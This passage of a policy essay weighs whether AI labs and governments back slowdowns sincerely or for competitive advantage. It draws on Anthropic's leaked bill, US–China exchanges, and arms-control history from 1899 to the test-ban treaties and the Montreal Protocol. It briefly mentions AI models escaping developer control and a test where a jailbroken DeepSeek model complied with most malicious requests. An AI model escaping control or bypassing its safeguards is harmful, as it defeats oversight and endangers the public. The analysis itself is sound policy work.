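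These pauses probably slowed OpenAI down, but they came after its own systems had caused trouble. A company might stop in that situation to avoid further damage, lawsuits or a loss of customers, whether or not it worried about catastrophe. By the same standard, Meta deserves some credit for holding back its Muse agent.

In February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. According to Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, the organisers of the November statement cited this decision against it. Dropping the commitments removed some of the best evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, because a binding promise to stop alone could hurt the company that made it, and a calculating company would avoid making one. Anthropic could argue, though, that slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule.

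Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. But Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice.

### Does the proposed rule bind its author most?

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

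The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block the model. The court would not have deferred to the department or to outside evaluators, and it would have had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

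Under the draft, outside evaluators would have assessed each lab, but these evaluators could have certified themselves and taken payment from the labs they examined. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on frontier AI.

Most of these criticisms come from a comparison with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two members of Congress introduced in July. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act sets standards for evaluators and would make it much easier to block a model. But Hashim found Anthropic's draft better on company security, models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research.

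The leaked bill therefore counts against Anthropic on this test, since it would have protected the company from the government. But it is a poor example of raising rivals' costs, because weak audits and a high bar for blocking models would have protected laggards too. It is closer to companies obtaining weak rules, the outcome Wei's experts feared most.

Hashim thinks Anthropic was focused on protecting itself because the Trump administration had targeted it. Mowshowitz similarly thought Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone. A company can fear both AI and a hostile government, but fear of the government seems to have influenced this draft more.

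Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson calling the draft "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, promised to rewrite the section on state laws. He said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because some of Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Mowshowitz accepted that a draft bill need not be a company's ideal law, but still thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic had offered this one.

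Six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed a stricter law that would leave states free to go further in most areas. The law would bind Anthropic at least as much as its rivals, since Anthropic's models were ranked first at the time. The company may have learned from its critics or given in to them. Either way, the private draft may be better evidence of what Anthropic would settle for than the essay, which is better evidence of what the company wants the public to think it supports.

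Zuckerberg does no better on this test, since the White House Accord that he drafted binds Meta very little.

The leaders also disagree with each other. Anthropic is at odds with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal to require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. If all three were only protecting a shared lead, they would be more likely to want the same rule.

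### Do people in the same firm disagree?

On 28 July, Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed the letter asking for tools to pace AI. The same day, Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that controlling the technology tightly would mean "abandoning our values". Both men work for Meta, so the company's place in the race can't explain both positions.

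But the disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the letter asked only for the option of slowing down later. Someone could want that option and still think competitors exaggerate the danger. Zhao's interests also differ from Zuckerberg's, because a well-known scientist can move to another lab if Meta falls further behind, while Zuckerberg's fortune depends on Meta.

Of the 1,134 people who had signed by that day, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. This could mean that people at leading labs are more worried, or that worried people prefer to work at Anthropic. It may also just reflect how free employees felt to sign, since Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter. Meta employees who signed publicly disagreed with their chief executive, so each of their signatures is probably better evidence of personal conviction than one from Anthropic.

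### Do views change when rank changes?

The companies' records since 2023 give little sign that they change their positions to suit their rank in the race. Google became more supportive of regulation after it fell behind, the opposite of what a calculating firm should do. Anthropic was already near the front when it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, so a change in rank doesn't explain that decision either.

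Incidents seem to explain some changes in support better than rank does. Altman said he felt the Hugging Face attack viscerally when OpenAI's rank had barely moved, and the attack was one of Amodei's reasons in September for wanting a slowdown. This fits the idea that leaders see trouble first. But an incident also brings public anger and the threat of harsher laws, which would give even a self-interested company a reason to sound more worried.

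Meta is a weak test case because neither its rank nor its views have changed much. Stronger evidence would be Meta still opposing a speed limit after taking a clear lead, or Anthropic still asking for one after falling well behind.

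## Why leading and trailing states take different sides

A lab that wants to slow its rivals can ask a government to make them slow down, but a government that wants to slow a rival government has no higher authority to ask. Companies that disliked US fuel economy and tobacco rules had to obey them or go to court, whereas a state that dislikes a treaty can refuse to sign it, or sign it and later leave. A leading state that wants a slowdown therefore has to offer the laggard something or put pressure on it.

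States race for security as well as money. The condition for backing a rule still applies to them, but with the change in security replacing the change in competitive profit. Meta could lose the AI race and still sell advertising, but a state that fell far behind a hostile rival might lose territory or its independence. It would therefore want a much larger cut in the risk of catastrophe before it gave up any of its position in the race.

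States can seek an advantage through treaties, much as firms do through regulation. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims that states pursue in arms control: disarmament, stability and advantage. The Nixon administration combined these aims when it negotiated the 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union limiting missile defences.

### Why inspection can be too revealing

Agreements to limit weapons are rare, even though two rivals that both arm often end up poorer and in the same relative position as before. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a state could remove this fear by letting inspectors in. But inspectors who look for forbidden weapons also see other things, such as weak defences, that would help an enemy.

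In their model, one state can arm in secret and the other watches it. The first state will keep to a deal if:

chance that cheating comes to light × value of the deal ≥ chance that arming succeeds × gain from success − cost of arming

The value of the deal is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war. Cheating becomes known if the rival detects it, or if the cheating succeeds and the new weapons become obvious. The full formula also discounts future gains, but the following example omits this discounting.

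Suppose a secret programme costs 1 per period and has a 10% chance of success, which is worth 100, while the deal is worth 30. The expected net gain from cheating is then 9, so deterring it requires at least a 30% chance that the cheating is exposed. Success itself exposes the programme, which accounts for 10 percentage points, so the rival must detect about 22% of unsuccessful attempts. If the chance of success were 20%, the rival would have to detect about 54% of unsuccessful attempts.

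Spies might catch 22%, in which case the two states would need no inspectors, but they probably couldn't catch 54%. If inspections thorough enough to catch more than 40% revealed so much that the rival would rather attack or build up its forces than keep the deal, no level of inspection would satisfy both sides. The faster a state can arm in secret, the more likely this deadlock becomes.

Coe and Vaynman found the problem in several negotiations. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that guarded him, which had also hidden the weapons programmes. The United States was helping Saddam's opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he still had something to hide.

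The United States and the Soviet Union solved the problem once. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. In the second round of talks, they proposed intrusive inspections at a single production site, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was banned but revealed nothing else about it. Soviet leaders also decided that inspections would embarrass their military more than endanger it. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

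The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Other disagreements also stood in the way of arms control, so the need for secrecy doesn't necessarily account for all of that spending. But the problem could well be severe for AI. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the dilemma states face when they want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. The same chips can train a model for hospitals or for hackers, and an inspector who checked what a lab was training might also learn how to copy the model.

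### A laggard asks for a freeze in 1899

In 1898, Tsar Nicholas II of Russia invited other governments to a conference on limiting arms. Russia had a huge army but was short of money and behind in artillery. Germany and France were buying field guns that fired much faster than older ones, and Russian ministers expected Austria-Hungary to do the same. The war minister first suggested that Russia and Austria-Hungary agree to go without the new guns.

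At the 1899 Hague conference, Russia proposed that states freeze the size of their armies and their military budgets for five years, and their naval budgets for three. Germany, which had the stronger economy and the newer guns, refused. Its military delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, replied that the cost of arms was not crushing the German people. He added that a limit on troop numbers would ignore railways, training and everything else that makes an army strong. Most of the other military experts agreed that they couldn't freeze troop numbers without also regulating these other factors.

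Russia supported a freeze although it was behind, and Germany opposed one although it was ahead, which is the reverse of what we would see if leaders favoured slowdowns and laggards opposed them. A freeze favours neither side only if both would otherwise advance equally fast. Russia expected to fall further behind, so a freeze would have helped it. Schwarzhoff's objection on Germany's behalf was also reasonable, because Russia was still building railways that would bring its army to the front sooner. Both governments argued in general terms for the outcome that suited them.

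The 1899 Hague Peace Conference agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, which nobody could yet do well. When governments renewed the ban in 1907, Germany and France, which by then had working airships, did not sign.

### The leader's offer in 1946

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines, and inspect every country for secret programmes. Under his plan, no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had only once the controls were working.

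Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then settle the details of control. In December, the UN commission on atomic energy approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further because the Soviet Union did not consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

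Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. If the American plan had failed halfway, the United States would have kept its bombs, while the Soviet Union would already have halted its programme and shown foreigners its factories and mines. If the Soviet plan had failed, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether Soviet scientists were still working on theirs.

Inspection was a real obstacle as well as a convenient excuse. The Soviet Union kept much more secret than the United States did, so it had more to lose from admitting foreign inspectors. But Coe and Vaynman quote a 1951 report in which the CIA warned that thorough inspections would expose American secrets too.

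The Baruch Plan fits the prediction that leaders favour rules and laggards refuse them, but it doesn't show whether the leader was sincere. Some of the scientists and officials behind it plainly dreaded an arms race, but the plan would have stopped every competitor before the United States gave anything up. Historians still disagree about whether Baruch meant the terms to be acceptable.

### Testing first and signing later

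A state can't be confident in a new type of nuclear weapon until it has tested one. A test ban therefore comes close to freezing what states know about weapon design, which suits states that have already learned what they need.

The Soviet Union was the first to stop nuclear testing, in March 1958, although the United States had carried out nearly twice as many tests. It had just finished a series of tests, while the Americans and British were about to begin one, so it gave up little by stopping then. All three countries paused from November 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961.

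In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. They left out underground tests, which could look like earthquakes on the instruments of the time. The United States wanted seven inspections a year to check suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. As Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts, the three countries banned only the tests they could monitor without inspectors.

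France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France had tested its first bomb in 1960, and China was about to test one. China called the treaty a fraud that would preserve the nuclear monopoly of the countries that had written it. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

In the 1990s, governments negotiated a ban on all nuclear tests. France finished its last series of tests in January 1996, and China tested until 29 July. Both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September, the day it opened for signature. By then they had enough data to rely on their weapons, though both had tested less than the United States, which had carried out more than a thousand tests to China's 45. India, which had tested only once, refused to sign and tested again in 1998.

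A laggard may refuse a ban only until it reaches a level of capability it considers good enough, even if the leader is still far ahead. Leaders that support a ban don't always follow through. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate voted against ratifying it in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could detect small secret tests. The treaty has still not come into force.

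### Autonomous weapons and the votes of bystanders

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a further human decision. Governments have discussed limits on them in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention that works by consensus, so a single military power can block a decision. The United States has long preferred non-binding commitments, and Russia, Israel and India have also resisted legally binding rules. China said in 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them, and defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would count.

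Most governments that want a treaty, such as Austria, Costa Rica and Mexico, have no prospect of leading in these weapons. Since they are not competing, even a small cut in the danger is reason enough for them to support a rule. Their votes can isolate the leaders but are poor evidence of what a laggard would accept. Pakistan is better evidence, because it was an early supporter of a ban and its main rival, India, has more money to spend on such weapons.

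The leaders' resistance differs from the American offer of 1946, but both fit a leader that wants to keep its advantage. The Baruch Plan would have stopped other countries from building the nuclear weapons the United States already had, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons would stop the leaders from using technology in which they expect to do well. Such a ban would also be hard to enforce, because a human-controlled drone can look exactly like one that picks its own targets. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that agreements on military AI may bring little security without credible verification.

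### Fixed shares for unequal navies

States of unequal strength have sometimes agreed on limits that preserved the gap between them. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the five main naval powers stopped building large warships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and fixed the size of their fleets. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and similar vessels, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each.

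Japan had wanted 70% of the American total and got 60%. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the largest size allowed. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted because he thought Japan would do worse in an open race. The navy already took up nearly a third of the government's budget, and American shipyards could build far more. The United States and Britain also promised not to add fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, which made it harder for them to fight near Japan. American code-breakers had helped the leader's side by reading telegrams that showed Tokyo would settle for 60%.

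The United States also made a sacrifice by scrapping ships under construction that would probably have given it the world's strongest fleet. It traded a larger future lead for a smaller one that cost less to maintain.

Coe and Vaynman explain why the powers could agree to limit battleships but not armies or aircraft. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and American officials considered them "easy to count and difficult to hide". Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, because a factory that made passenger planes could soon make bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks were so low. Its First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have shown France how little Britain's promise of protection was worth.

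Many Japanese officers never accepted the ratio, which kept Japan from catching up however fast it grew. Japan demanded equality with the United States and Britain, then gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty. The limits on its fleet ended two years later. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed, and hid the ship's true size. A fixed ratio can hold as long as the laggard expects to do worse without it, but it gives a rising power a reason to leave.

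### Restraint in exchange for technology

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is even more unequal. It allows nuclear weapons only to the five countries that tested one before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The other members promise never to acquire them and let international inspectors check their civilian nuclear plants. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

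The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members without nuclear weapons develop nuclear technology but not build a bomb. It sets no limit on the leaders' arsenals, which kept growing until the mid-1980s, when they reached a combined total of about 70,000 warheads. Almost every country has joined anyway. Many members had no serious plan to build a bomb, so they were closer to bystanders than to laggards, and several that could have built one, including West Germany and Japan, had American protection. A country that gave up the bomb also gained if its neighbours did the same.

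Countries that badly wanted the bomb mostly stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India refused to join a treaty that permanently divided the world into nuclear and non-nuclear states, and Pakistan and Israel also stayed out. North Korea joined, but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty offers states civilian nuclear technology in return for giving up the bomb, much like the deal in Stafford and Trager's model, in which a laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares others. This exchange seems to attract states that want the civilian technology more than they fear their rivals.

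### How Trump responded to the September call

The United States was the leading state when Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, and President Trump rejected the idea within two days. He told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins, and called the people who wanted to slow it down a negative force (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He also spoke of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and insisted that the United States must keep its lead over China (CNA, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*, 2026). He wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

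Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had made a related argument earlier in the year, which implied that keeping the lead was a safety policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him as writing that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, nevertheless agreed at a summit in Washington later that month to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

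When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). BigGo Finance is a minor outlet, and the phrase is vague. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day that the presidents had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither commitment limits how fast anyone can develop AI. The United States had tightened its chip export rules just before the meeting.

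### What China objected to

On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for cooperation when asked about Amodei's essay. He warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace. China's commerce ministry was harsher and called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

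Both ministries were responding to Amodei's plan, which called for democracies to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", according to *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026). His essay also asked Washington to stop selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society told ABC News that this raises an obvious question in Beijing about what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States also restricts China's access to computing power.

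China had already set out its preferred terms. In June, a foreign ministry spokesperson said AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries and should not become an arena of confrontation, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). In July, Xi called for a "just and equitable" system of global AI governance, a phrase that appears in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026). These are the arguments of a country that wants a say in the rules and access to the technology, and they do not commit China to any limit on its own labs.

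China may not be racing the United States to build AGI. Transformer notes that the Chinese government's main AI plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power into one large project, which it would probably have to do to build AGI quickly. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they are pursuing AGI, but these companies invest far less than American labs.

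Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also conclude that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, but warn that the United States could provoke it into doing so. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer leave its rival less safe, and the rival responds. If Rendall and colleagues are right, China trails in AI models but is only partly taking part in the race that most worries Amodei, and it might accept limits on superintelligence more readily than limits on ordinary AI.

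### Anthropic's argument for a longer lead

In May, four months before Amodei's call, his company Anthropic published *2028* (2026), which argues that the United States should extend its lead. The paper describes two possible futures. In one, the United States enforces its chip controls more strictly and stops Chinese labs from copying American models, and by 2028 it is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it does neither, and China nearly catches up.

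Anthropic considers China's government dangerous because it already uses AI to censor and repress its citizens and to hack other countries, and could use stronger AI to dominate democracies. Anthropic's more direct safety concern is that when rivals are nearly level, companies feel pressure to release AI models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Roussel and colleagues support this point.

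The company also cites evidence that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, but SaferAI's more recent results for GLM-5.2 suggest the problem persists.

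A longer lead would also let the United States slow down more, since Amodei would limit any slowdown to the size of the lead. If American labs worked at half speed while Chinese labs continued at full speed, the American lead would shrink by one month every two months. At that rate, a three-month lead would last six months and an 18-month lead would last three years.

Anthropic's claim that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large is harder to support with historical evidence. The United States never had a larger lead in nuclear weapons than in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected its offer. The two countries agreed to limit long-range missiles only in 1972, when the Soviet Union had more land-based ones than the United States, although Coe and Vaynman attribute much of that agreement to satellites that could count the missiles. The Washington treaty supports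 Anthropic's claim better, because Japan signed when it expected to lose an open race. A lead seems to help when the laggard believes that it can't catch up and that the leader will keep the agreement.

Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that an overwhelming American lead could also make China fear it is running out of time to act, and tempt it to move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack on a nuclear power is hard to imagine in ordinary circumstances, but more plausible if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

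### Safety as a way to hold China back

Chinese critics say the safety argument is a cover for containing China. An editorial in the state-run Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei wants China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead, Stan reported. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

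Much of this is true. Anthropic openly says it wants to hold back Chinese AI, and it would earn more if Chinese labs could no longer copy its models. The disagreement is about why it wants this, and the company's statements alone can't settle that. The critics have their own interests too, since China's government would like the United States to lift its chip controls.

American companies have also used fear of China to argue for opposite policies. Transformer describes how Amodei invoked it to support tighter chip controls, while the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign that warned California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". Because the argument can support opposite policies, its use reveals little about a company's motives. But it does damage trust. A participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that America's stated aim of "global dominance in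 AI" made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules.

### Why a leading state may refuse what a leading firm wants

The cases give little support to a general rule that leading states favour slowdowns.

| Case | Who was ahead | Who asked for the limit | Who resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms freeze, 1899 | Germany, in artillery and money | Russia | Germany |
| Battleship ratios, 1922 | Britain and the United States | The United States | Japan at first, over its share |
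| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The United States | The United States | The Soviet Union |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | The United States, then the Soviet Union | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | France and China |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The United States and the Soviet Union | Both leaders and many bystanders | India, Pakistan and Israel |
| Complete test ban, 1996 | The United States and Russia | Leaders and many bystanders | India; France and China until they had finished testing |
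| Binding rules on autonomous weapons | The United States and other military powers | Mostly bystanders | The United States, Russia, Israel and India |
| Amodei's call, 2026 | The United States | American companies | The US government; China objected to the terms |

Leading states asked for limits in the nuclear and naval cases, but those limits mostly preserved a lead they already had. They resisted limits that would have held back weapons they still hoped to develop. Trailing states refused limits that would have left them permanently behind, and accepted limits when they had reached a level they found acceptable or expected to do worse without a deal. These cases can't show how often leaders favour limits, because they are famous ones, and historians pay less attention to proposals that no government took seriously.

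A state's support for a slowdown therefore seems to depend more on what it expects to happen without a deal than on its rank in the race. DuPont likewise supported limits on CFCs only once it expected strict rules anyway. But DuPont could rely on governments to bind its competitors, and even then it wanted assurances that the Montreal Protocol would not favour the Europeans. The United States has no higher authority it can rely on to bind China.

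This helps to explain how Trump and Amodei could disagree even though one leads the country that is ahead and the other the company that is ahead. A half-speed limit on every American lab would bind Anthropic's closest rivals, OpenAI and Google, so Anthropic would keep its lead over them for longer. But unless China slowed down too, the United States would be slowing down alone, and could use up a three-month lead in half a year.

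## Terms that could bring trailing labs and states in

A slowdown that binds only the leaders gives laggards time to catch up, so a lasting one needs the laggards' agreement. That depends partly on what others offer them for joining and partly on what they would lose by staying out. With both added to the condition for backing a rule, a racer joins an agreement if:

change in competitive profit + payment for joining + penalty avoided by joining + (expected cut in the probability of catastrophe × stake) > 0

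Suppose a freeze would cost a laggard its chance of catching up, which it values at $8 billion, and a catastrophe would cost it $40 billion. If the laggard expects the freeze to cut the probability of catastrophe by five percentage points, the lower risk is worth $2 billion to it, so it needs a payment of $6 billion to join. If it expects a cut of 20 points, the lower risk is worth $8 billion, so it can join without payment.

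| Cut in risk the laggard expects | Value of that cut to the laggard | Payment it needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $8 billion |
| 5 points | $2 billion | $6 billion |
| 10 points | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| 20 points | $8 billion | None |

Evidence about risk can therefore replace some of the payment. Each additional percentage point of risk that the laggard believes a freeze would remove lowers the payment by $400 million, and the same evidence may persuade other laggards. But evidence reduces the payment much less for a laggard that would lose little in a catastrophe. If it would lose only $4 billion, a 20-point cut in risk is worth $800 million to it. A laggard may also discount warnings from a leader that would profit from the freeze.

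The leader can often afford to pay a rival to accept a freeze. If the freeze ends a chance of catching up that is worth $8 billion to the rival, the leader's position may improve by a similar amount. The leader could then pay $6 billion and come out ahead, even if it saw no danger in the technology. If there are several leaders, though, each would rather let another one pay.

A $6 billion penalty for staying out gives the laggard the same incentive to join as a $6 billion payment would. But the penalty has to stop when the laggard joins, since otherwise it gives the laggard no reason to do so.

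### Letting laggards catch up

Under a ceiling set at the leader's level, laggards give up only the chance to overtake. This attracts labs with enough computing power to reach the ceiling, such as Meta, but appeals less to labs that mostly copy. It puts off leaders, who give up their lead and gain only lower risk. A ceiling also leaves the labs level with each other. In several models, rivals race hardest when they are level, so lifting the ceiling could start a more dangerous race than the one it stopped.

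An exemption for small developers attracts start-ups and universities and addresses the complaint that safety rules entrench big companies. But it puts off labs just above the threshold, which pay the full cost of compliance without a leader's revenue. An exemption with a threshold set in dollars also covers more powerful systems as training gets cheaper. If the cost of reaching a given capability halved every year, a system that costs $1 billion to train today would fall below SB 1047's threshold of $100 million in a little over three years.

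### Slowing first, sharing and paying

Leaders can slow down first and ask laggards to follow. This requires no sacrifice from laggards up front, and a leader that gives up revenue provides some evidence that it believes its own warnings. But slowing down first puts off the leader's investors, and also its government if a rival state is close behind. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any lab from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. The approach fails if the laggard catches up and doesn't slow down.

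Sharing models or safety research attracts laggards and bystanders that want to use AI more than they want to build it, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty attracted states that wanted nuclear power more than nuclear weapons. It repels leaders that depend on selling their models, and it fails if the shared work also helps laggards race. For example, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, which later made chatbots much easier to sell. Research on protecting model weights from theft is probably safer to share.

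OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI asked for no payment, though a laggard that joins the winner keeps some influence over the result.

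The promise's weakness was that OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) does not repeat the promise. He writes only that OpenAI expects to need periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further.

Payments for slowing down appeal to laggards that doubt the danger, since they can accept the money without changing their minds. The taxpayers or shareholders who provide the money dislike the arrangement. Some companies may also start racing in order to be paid to stop.

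Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, factories in developing countries could earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that they produced as waste. The credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas, so factories had a reason to produce more of it. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013. Payments for slowing AI could avoid creating a similar incentive by going only to labs that were already close to the frontier on some earlier date.

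### Making refusal costly

Denying chips or markets to outsiders works best on laggards that depend on the leaders for both. It drives away laggards that resent this dependence, and it fails against those that can find another source. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies in Europe and elsewhere could pool their computing power and probably produce frontier models within a few years, though keeping up would take much more investment. States with that option have less to fear from exclusion.

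*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares penalties with rewards in a model of an AI race. A careful racer can penalize a reckless one by slowing it down, or reward another careful one by speeding it up, but either action also slows the racer that takes it. Without these incentives, reckless play can win even when everyone would be better off playing safe. If the prize is large enough, a penalty that stops both racers completely makes careful play spread in all such cases. When the risk is low, however, penalties can hold back progress that would have benefited everyone.

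Rewards don't have that drawback, but in this model they work by making careful racers faster, so they suit a safety standard better than a slowdown.

An agreement can also be written to take effect only once enough racers have joined. This attracts racers that fear being the only ones to slow down, and it removes the incentive to stay out and catch up while others slow down. If the leaders would slow down anyway, the laggard's signature might cut the risk by only one more point, worth $400 million, and refusing would let it gain on them. If the agreement fails without the laggard, refusing means the race continues as before, while joining cuts the risk by the full five points.

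Requiring every racer to join before a slowdown takes effect puts off those that want quick action, and the slowdown never starts if even one refuses. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, for example, has never taken effect because 44 named countries must all ratify it first, and some have not.

### How the Montreal Protocol won over China and India

The Montreal Protocol combined several of these terms, and every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least 11 countries or blocs that together used two-thirds of the controlled chemicals, so no small country could block it by holding out. It met this condition and took effect on 1 January 1989.

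The treaty let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year delay its limits by ten years. After members tightened the treaty, rich countries had to phase out CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with a few exceptions for essential uses.

The grace period was not enough for China and India. Most of their people did not yet own a refrigerator, and both governments objected to paying for expensive substitutes to solve a problem that rich countries had caused. In June 1990, members meeting in London agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. They gave it $160 million for its first three years and promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

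Rich and developing countries have seven seats each on the fund's governing committee, and a vote needs a majority of both groups. In 1999 the committee agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC production. The fund released the money in instalments as the countries showed they were meeting their targets. It has approved more than $4 billion since 1991.

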